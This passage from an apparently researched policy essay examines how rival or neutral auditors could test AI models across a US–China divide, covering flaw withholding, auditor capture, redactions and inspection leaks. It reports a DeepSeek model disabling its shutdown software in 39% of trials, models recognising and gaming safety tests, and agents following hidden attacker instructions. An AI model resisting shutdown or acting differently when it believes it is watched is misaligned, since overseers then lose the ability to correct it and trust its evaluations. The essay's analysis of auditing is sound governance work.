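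In the earlier example, the rival withheld a quarter of all the flaws it found. A real intelligence service would be choosier about which flaws to withhold, and that undermines a clean report more. Suppose 30 models in 100 have a serious flaw, and 10 of those flaws would let an attacker take control of the model's agents. The rival's experts find 80% of both the takeover flaws and the ordinary ones. They report all the ordinary flaws they find but withhold half of the takeover flaws. They also wrongly fail 2% of the sound models.

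About 79 models then get a clean report, and six of them have a takeover flaw. The experts missed the flaw in two of the six and deliberately hid it in the other four. A clean report from testers who disclosed everything would cut the chance of a takeover flaw from 10% to under 3%, but one from these testers cuts it only to nearly 8%. The host is worse off than the 8% suggests, because its rival already knows how to use the flaw in four of those six models.

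The relying state's own ministers could also be misled. If the red team answers to an intelligence service, the civilian officials who decide whether to honour the agreement may see the same clean report as everyone else.

The relying state has reasons to disclose the flaws its experts find. If its companies use the host's model, an unrepaired flaw exposes them too. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from the American standards agency NIST, reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Criminals or a third country might also find a flaw in a widely used model. So the relying state would be most tempted to conceal flaws in models that its own side hardly uses, such as a closed system built for the host's government or army.

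Developers of open-weight models cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so publicly disclosing a flaw gives attackers a method that keeps working on those copies. A tester could reasonably warn the developer privately instead. An agreement that required testers to publish everything would be dangerous in such cases.

### The same Chinese models, tested by different hands

Rival and other testers have similar access to Chinese open-weight models, so their verdicts on these models come closest to a direct comparison of the two groups.

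The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, is an example of a rival state's tester. Its hostility is partly official policy. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and to look for security vulnerabilities that arise from using "adversaries' AI systems". When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models.

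The centre's later work is more balanced than a pure partisan's would be. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the Beijing company's model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it resisted CAISI's automated search for new ones better than other open-weight models, though less well than closed American models. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it helped with all ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models. The students in the 1973 experiment would have left out the favourable findings. CAISI may have included them because anyone with the weights can check its results, or because its staff are scientists with reputations of their own.

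Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on short tasks. CAISI also judged the two models equal in hacking. On long simulated attacks, AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5. The two institutes also broadly agree on the model's safeguards, which hardly hindered AISI's hacking tests.

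The verdicts on DeepSeek V4 Pro are further apart. DeepSeek's own figures put it about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI said eight months. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it comparable to a model released five months earlier. On long attacks, AISI found it weaker than a second-rank model released seven months earlier. The developer was kindest, the rival harshest and the ally in between, as their interests would lead one to expect. However, CAISI's eight months is an average over five subjects, including mathematics and software engineering, while AISI measured only hacking. CAISI also used private tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and chose its set of tests before seeing the results. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had criticised DeepSeek's models for costing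 more.

None of this fairly compares rival and neutral testers, and no fair comparison seems to exist. The United Kingdom is an American ally, and its institute works closely with CAISI. In July 2026 the two tested a third Chinese model together, so *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives only their joint findings. It scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on a public test of attack-building, on which CAISI had reported 21.4% earlier that month. If a score can shift that much between two reports CAISI worked on, small gaps between different testers mean very little.

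CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra safety filters, as a private user would, and compared its refusals with those of American models whose filters were on. Some of the American advantage in refusals therefore comes from filters that users of an open-weight model can leave off. CAISI warns that testing through Z.ai's service might give different results. Most of the tests were also fixed sets of questions, which give a hostile tester little chance to try harder.

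Another problem is that models can recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting evaluations to detecting them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning, for example, described one scenario as probably fictional. If a model behaves better when a scenario looks like a test, the team with the most realistic scenarios will find the most failures, whichever government that team works for.

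Few safety results are available from the host's side. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Nine of those 31 had results published by launch day.

One exception suggests that testers from a developer's own country can also find embarrassing flaws. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published tests of a newer DeepSeek model. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The rate fell to 2% when the testers instructed the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun received no money, free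 computing or special access from DeepSeek and used the public interface. The American government's testers at CAISI had not reported this problem, apparently because they tested for different things. Their reports on DeepSeek contain no comparable shutdown test.

A fair trial would use the method of the auditing games. A referee would plant flaws in several copies of one model, then give American, Chinese and neutral teams the same access, time and computing power. The number of planted flaws each team found would show how well it searched. It would be weak evidence of whether the team would withhold real flaws, because nobody gains a weapon by hiding a flaw the referee already knows about.

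## How independent can a neutral auditor be?

An auditor from a country with no part in the rivalry can still come to depend on the host. The host may choose the auditor, pay it, decide what it can see and approve what it publishes. Each of these gives the auditor a reason to go easy on the model. As the worked example showed, even a modest chance that the auditor is captured makes clean reports less reassuring.

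Nobody has measured how often hosts win over AI auditors, but economists have measured a similar problem among factory inspectors in India and tested a remedy.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits by private firms, which the factories themselves hired and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor caught filing false readings could lose its licence. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000.

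In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system. A lottery chose each of these plants' auditors, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

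Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems across eight pollutants, using rates derived from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 38% |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |

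Under the old system, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the back-checks found. Their invented readings tended to fall just below the limit. For one kind of air pollution, auditors reported 73% of plants in that range, while back-checks found only 19% there. Presumably a plant that narrowly complied attracted less attention than one that appeared to pollute very little.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution when they were assigned by lottery and paid from a central fund. So the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people. This suggests that choosing a reputable auditor for AI is no substitute for fixing the auditor's incentives.

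The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. An AI developer might likewise repair a model sooner if it expected an honest report, but only if somebody would act on the report.

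The experiment cannot show which of the changes were responsible for the results, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that each part needs the others. Auditors can take higher pay without doing more work if nobody checks them, and back-checks achieve little if a reputation for leniency still wins customers. The package also did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for that air pollutant, while the back-checks found only 14% there.

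The share of violations reported rose from about 0.35 to 0.86. If we treat that share as a detection rate in the worked example, with false alarms at 2%, the improvement would reduce the chance of a serious flaw after a clean report from 22% to 6%. AI auditors would almost certainly gain less, because the Gujarat auditors already knew how to measure pollution and only had to be willing to report it truthfully, whereas a red team willing to report every flaw can still miss one.

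Back-checks are also harder to use in AI audits. A second team can check a pollution reading by taking it again, but checking a search that found no flaws requires a new search. Planted flaws, like those in the auditing games, could replace back-checks. But the host would probably have to help plant them, and it could tip off an auditor it had already won over.

AI companies currently choose their own auditors, and some pay them. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work but acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. METR, the Californian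 auditor, took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

Central funding would be easier to arrange than a lottery, which needs several competent auditors to draw from. Few organisations can attack a frontier model well, and a host would object strongly to admitting one it had never met.

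### Drifting towards the client

Even if an auditor's pay is flat and guaranteed, knowing who hired it may affect its judgement. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the case files of the same group of sex offenders and score each offender on two standard risk scales. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence.

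Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts scoring the same file. The gaps were wider on the scale that required more personal judgement than on the one based mostly on counting facts such as past convictions.

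AI auditing relies heavily on judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Two honest auditors could read the same evidence differently, and each could favour its client without noticing. Testing a narrow claim, with the number of attempts and the definition of failure fixed in advance, leaves less room for either problem. Not telling graders which country's model produced an output also helps, though the model's style might reveal it.

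Friendship can create similar loyalties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) firmly concludes that it is not, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself.

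METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that Anthropic's February 2026 report does not adequately support its conclusion. Publicly criticizing the company that supplies its access is fairly good evidence of METR's independence. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if a harsher finding could end the relationship, and a distrustful government would have to guess at that.

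### Granting access

An auditor that the host can dismiss at any time has to consider how the host will react to each finding. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Even an institute run by an allied government could not require the company to submit it. Some in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review such models in future.

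A month later, Anthropic went much further with METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. METR's predecessor had far narrower access to GPT-4. But the METR team at Anthropic was still a small team in a large company, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

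Anthropic's requirements for an evaluator include independence, meaning that the evaluator owns no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team can easily avoid owning shares, but avoiding operational dependence is much harder when the host supplies the desks, the data and the people to interview.

A treaty could set the minimum access an auditor must have, including which model versions it may test, how many queries it may run and which staff it may question. It could also let the auditor publicly declare a test incomplete if the host withdrew any of this access. Without such a rule, a host could shut out an auditor who was about to discover something and blame scheduling. The threat of a public declaration would deter only a host that cared about the agreement.

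### Approving the text

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

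The companies said they were worried about trade secrets, since an evaluator who has worked inside one laboratory could take its methods to a competitor. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Both measures would probably reduce leaks but make the evaluators less independent. Staff would speak less freely to evaluators in front of a colleague, and an auditor barred from other laboratories would depend more on the one where it worked.

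The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, an auditor may need to know how a company trained a model to explain why the model misbehaves. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

METR's two reports that autumn show the effects of different publication terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on October 20 under terms agreed before the new access began. It examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

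METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

The internal version of Anthropic's report contained examples that the company kept out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured. METR was free to say this, but outsiders could not see the examples and judge for themselves how much weaker the monitoring was. Even METR relied on the company's account, since Jurkovic and colleagues based their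 review solely on the internal report.

By then the terms for future work had improved. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. In its next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, including an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

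An earlier disagreement about the same subject shows why the missing evidence matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private report, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "not yet two" and "about two" give readers rather different impressions.

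METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is a useful safeguard because it lets readers tell which reports have findings that depend on redacted material. METR made an equivalent statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, saying that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions.

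A rival government would find heavy redactions much harder to accept than METR's usual readers do. It would have to trust the conclusion of an auditor it had not chosen, without seeing the evidence. The host's government could also classify material as a state secret, which no company can do. An agreement could limit redactions to a list of categories fixed in advance, refer disputes to a referee, and have the auditor issue its verdict in standard wording that the host cannot edit. The referee would need to read the disputed passages, which would expose the host's sensitive material to one more outsider.

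### From today's audits to treaty-grade ones

The host could still fool an auditor that had all these protections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far an audit guards against such deception.

Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor has limited access, relies heavily on what the company provides, and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word, and assesses the company as a whole. The paper recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

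Level 4, the "treaty-grade" level, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. That standard is very demanding for a state's models, because the auditor would have to establish, without taking the host's word, that the model under test is the one in use and that no more dangerous model is running in another data centre. The auditor would need records of computing power that the host could not falsify, and would have to keep monitoring after the audit because a company can change a model within days. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make the two upper levels possible.

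Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. Their admission that nobody can yet deliver the upper levels is easier to believe because it runs against that interest.

The levels mostly measure how well an auditor could resist a dishonest host, not whether the auditor is honest. Beijing would gain little assurance from a Level 4 audit by a team it considered an arm of Washington. Brundage and colleagues treat independence separately. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. A national government would approve its standards, which works within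 one country, but it is unclear which government would do so for two rivals.

### Is anyone neutral between the United States and China?

A third country may be independent of the host's AI companies but still need something from the host's government, such as access to computing chips. An auditor that automates its attacks uses a lot of computing power, and American companies design most of the best chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, while exempting 18 close partners. If the Trump administration had not dropped the rule that May, a Swiss or Singaporean auditor would have needed the US government's goodwill to get the chips for testing US models. An auditor could borrow the host's computers instead, but it would still depend on the host.

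A country can lose its neutrality in the eyes of others by joining an alliance or imposing sanctions. Sweden, long the standard example of a neutral state, joined NATO in 2024. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia has since refused to regard it as neutral, although it remains neutral under Swiss law. China could do the same if Switzerland joined Western sanctions in a crisis over Taiwan.

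An auditor that depends about equally on both powers may be the closest to neutral available. The United States must pay about 22% of the United Nations' regular budget and China about 20%, so each could hurt a UN auditor by withholding money. That threat would be weaker if both paid several years in advance into a fund that neither could freeze. An auditor that depends on both might still report that every model passed, to avoid offending either government.

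The two powers could also each nominate countries they trust, instead of agreeing on a true neutral. The two sides in the Korean War did this in the 1953 armistice, which set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or more weapons. The armistice defined a neutral nation as any nation whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. North Korea and China at first proposed the Soviet Union, which had armed them, but the United Nations Command refused. The Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies.

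The commission had four members and no way to break a tie. Its inspection teams were stationed at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, with half their officers from Sweden and Switzerland and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Swedes and Swiss complained that their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues blocked effective inspection in the North, while the Command complained that inspectors could watch its own ports closely. In 1956 the Command made the teams leave the South. A year later it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the ban on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea.

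The choice of members was only part of the problem, because both sides wanted to rearm and could have done so whoever inspected the shipments. But the even split meant that the commission could seldom agree on who had broken the rules first, which was the one thing outsiders needed it to establish.

After Poland and Czechoslovakia stopped being communist, North Korea pushed out the Czech delegation in 1993, once Czechoslovakia had split in two, and the Polish one in 1995. North Korea had valued these members as friends, so it had no use for them once they became closer to neutral.

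The two governments could choose an AI auditor by striking names from a long list until only auditors that both could tolerate remained, then drawing one by lot. They could run the lottery without a regulator. If seven auditors remained, numbered 0 to 6, each government could seal one of those numbers in an envelope. They would open both envelopes together, add the numbers and divide by seven, and the remainder would identify the auditor. As long as one government picked its number at random, the other could not steer the result. The weak point is the list, because each government would be tempted to strike auditors with a record of finding embarrassing flaws.

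## Which testers would a state let in, and which would leak less?

A government striking names from a list of auditors would also strike any auditor it suspected of leaking to its rival. It might prefer to admit nobody, even if its model were perfectly safe, because visitors learn a good deal more than whether the model is safe.

### Access that reassures also exposes

Rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races cost both sides money and inspectors could catch cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to what inspectors see besides cheating.

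In their mathematical model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. A deal has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state would do better to comply. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state gains more from keeping the deal than from using what it learns in a war or an arms race. The first condition sets a minimum level of access and the second a maximum. Suppose that deterring cheating takes enough access to catch 60% of violations, but with enough access to catch more than 40%, the monitoring state would also learn how to win a war. No level of access then meets both conditions, even if neither state intends to cheat.

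Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could open up until the other side was satisfied. Earlier scholars put more of the blame for the lack of deals on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block deals only because the inspections that would satisfy them would expose too much.

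Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, a weakness its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI developer might likewise keep testers out because its security is poor or its best model is worse than its rivals believe.

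American experts can test Chinese open-weight models without being let in, because the weights are public. Testing a closed model can carry more risk of leaks, since the weights, the training methods, customers' conversations and perhaps a military version may all sit on the same computers as the model under test. A host could lower the risk from any tester by first moving a copy of the model to separate machines, although the tester would then need some proof that the copy was genuine.

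### Separating the answer from the secret

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to AI by imagining that the United States and China declare large training runs to each other in advance. An inspector checking the size of a run might look at chips, network traffic and the training itself. The inspector could then also learn where the host is short of computing power and which sites do military work.

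Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the compliance signal from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The United States found a way to do the first of these in the 1980s, while negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles with the Soviet Union. It had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. According to Coe and Vaynman, it later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing details of permitted ones.

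An AI test could have a similar filter. A sealed system, perhaps a secure enclave (a protected area of a processor), could grade the model's answers and release only the number of failures. But unlike an inspector who spots a banned missile, a red team that finds a successful attack gains a weapon, because the attack that proves the flaw can also be used to exploit it. If the system releases only a number, the host cannot repair the flaw and nobody can replay the attack. A neutral tester could give the attack to the host and withhold it from the rival, but no filter can keep it from the rival if the rival's own experts wrote it and watched it work.

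Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown filtering would hold against a determined state. Better AI also makes spying easier, because a rival can store harmless-looking data and analyse it years later with stronger systems. A cautious host would therefore release less. The relying state would then be less certain and ask for more access, which would make the host more cautious still.

Technical methods cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Talks on AI testing could similarly stall over how many queries or days on site testers would get.

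### How much does a neutral save the host?

A rival state learns whatever its own expert sees, but it learns what a neutral tester sees only with some probability, q. If the host would suffer harm L when the rival learns everything a tester saw, the expected harm is L from the rival's expert and q × L from a neutral tester with the same access. If q is 0.2, the expected harm from the neutral tester is a fifth as large.

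But one reason to use a neutral is to give it more access. If the neutral's access is five times as revealing as the rival's, the expected harm is 0.2 × 5L, which is L again. In general, the neutral's advantage disappears once its access is 1/q times as revealing. The table uses invented figures, with the harm from a rival's black-box test set at 10.

| Tester and access | Harm if the rival learns everything | Chance that it does | Expected harm |
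|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, black-box | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Neutral, black-box | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Neutral, five times as revealing | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Neutral, five times as revealing, with the rival trying harder | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Neutral with a copy of the weights | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The fourth row is probably more realistic than the third, because spies will work harder to recruit an auditor who sees more. In the last row, even a 1% chance of a leak would make the host's expected loss from the neutral auditor as large as from a rival with black-box access. Hosts may also care about more than the average loss. Many governments would accept a small, certain loss to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing their best model.

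These figures suggest that a host should usually worry more about how much a tester can see than about who the tester is. They also suggest keeping teams small, although a smaller team would search less. If each member of a neutral team has an independent 2% chance of passing on everything they see, a team of 11 has about a 20% chance of a leak.

Neutral auditors who test both countries' models can carry secrets in both directions, even unintentionally. An auditor who saw a clever training method in a Chinese laboratory might ask an American one whether it had tried something similar, and so reveal the method. If secrets leak equally in both directions, the country that is behind gains more. A separate team for each country would help, but this would require twice as many skilled people.

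A neutral auditor must also convince the rival state that relies on its findings, and that state will want evidence. The more evidence the host state lets the auditor show, the more the rival legitimately learns about the host's models.

### Spies among the UN's inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq gave up its banned weapons. Its inspectors formally worked for the UN, but many were on loan from governments.

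In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes inspectors carrying radio equipment that picked up the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. In 1996 and 1997, couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, the United States and Israel, which Iraq had attacked with missiles during the Gulf War.

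The other operation apparently took place without UNSCOM's knowledge. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from the commission's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, relays a Washington Post report that the technicians hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. This had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not say whether it had told the commission. It maintained that everything it did was to help UNSCOM overcome Iraq's concealment. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, report that officials called the information a by-product of the inspectors' work.

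That defence was partly true, at least of the radio interceptions. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in a press report archived by Global Policy Forum that he had accepted American intelligence support hoping to find the weapons, and that it had helped against Iraq's concealment. UNSCOM needed skills and equipment it lacked, and accepting them from the United States gave a rival of Iraq access. A neutral AI auditor could make the same mistake by running its tests on software or servers supplied by one of the two powers.

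Iraq had good reason to be afraid because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. A thorough search for weapons had to include the palaces where he lived and the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as proof that it was still hiding them.

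Their suspicion was understandable, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until a defection in 1995. But the case shows that a refusal is hard to interpret. A state that blocks a test of its AI model may be hiding a dangerous model or protecting other secrets, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

Iraq first barred UNSCOM's American staff, then stopped cooperating altogether in October 1998, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq weapons inspections 1991 1998*. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December, and UNSCOM never returned.

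A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. Springer notes that 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the UN's nuclear agency, so people who knew the old system well thought it needed changing. UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, followed this advice:

- It employed its own staff, whom the United Nations plan described as international civil servants from "the broadest possible geographical base".
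- They were to "neither seek nor receive instructions from any Government", in the words of its head, Hans Blix, as the Acronym Institute reported.
- Governments could give it intelligence but could not expect any in return.
- Its money came from Iraqi oil sales under a UN programme, as UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* explains.

Blix still expected to hire some of UNSCOM's inspectors for their experience, but they would have to compete for the jobs and give UNMOVIC their full allegiance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*.

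These rules were sensible, but they did not persuade Iraq, which kept the inspectors out until it faced the threat of invasion in November 2002. The inspectors had less than four months to work and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. No American operation inside UNMOVIC like the earlier ones is publicly known. That is mildly encouraging, but the mission was too short to be a strong test. Staffing rules also do not stop anyone from bugging offices. Clare Short, a member of the British cabinet before the invasion, said in 2004 that British agents had spied on the office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan.

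UNSCOM is therefore better evidence against neutrals that borrow a rival's people and equipment than against neutrals in general.

### Iran and the nuclear agency's inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, already employs its inspectors directly, and states can object to individual ones. Iran has used that right to keep out people from countries it distrusts.

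Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It agreed to accept more inspectors, generally from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. That excluded Americans, although the United States was the government that most needed convincing. Washington accepted this and could supplement the inspections with findings from its own intelligence agencies.

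The deal also limited what the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information useful for bombing the bases. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman answer that Iran might have refused any deal without it, and that imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating.

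In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country after the United States, Britain, France and Germany criticised it at the agency. The barred inspectors were reportedly French and German. Nationality rules can deprive an inspectorate of some of its best people. An AI agreement could limit this loss by capping the number of testers a host may reject each year, or by letting it reject them only before their first visit.

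Iran's relations with the IAEA collapsed in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials and media accused the agency of helping Israel, including by passing on the names of nuclear scientists, but published no conclusive evidence. They also said a critical report by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had prepared the way for the attack. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

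Iran has still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on November 19. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

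Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential. The agency cannot verify what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

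In the leakage calculation, the reward raises q because it gives anyone who knows something a strong reason to sell it. The bombing raised L because a floor plan that was merely confidential in 2015 could now help an enemy choose a target. Iran may be using both as excuses, since it also benefits from uncertainty about its uranium. Either way, Iran did not need to prove that the agency had leaked before shutting it out.

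A host might therefore admit a neutral auditor in calm times and expel it in a crisis, when the rival government most wants to know what the host's AI can do. Replacing the auditor with the rival's experts would hardly help, because the host would probably expel them even sooner.

### What competing AI companies have offered each other

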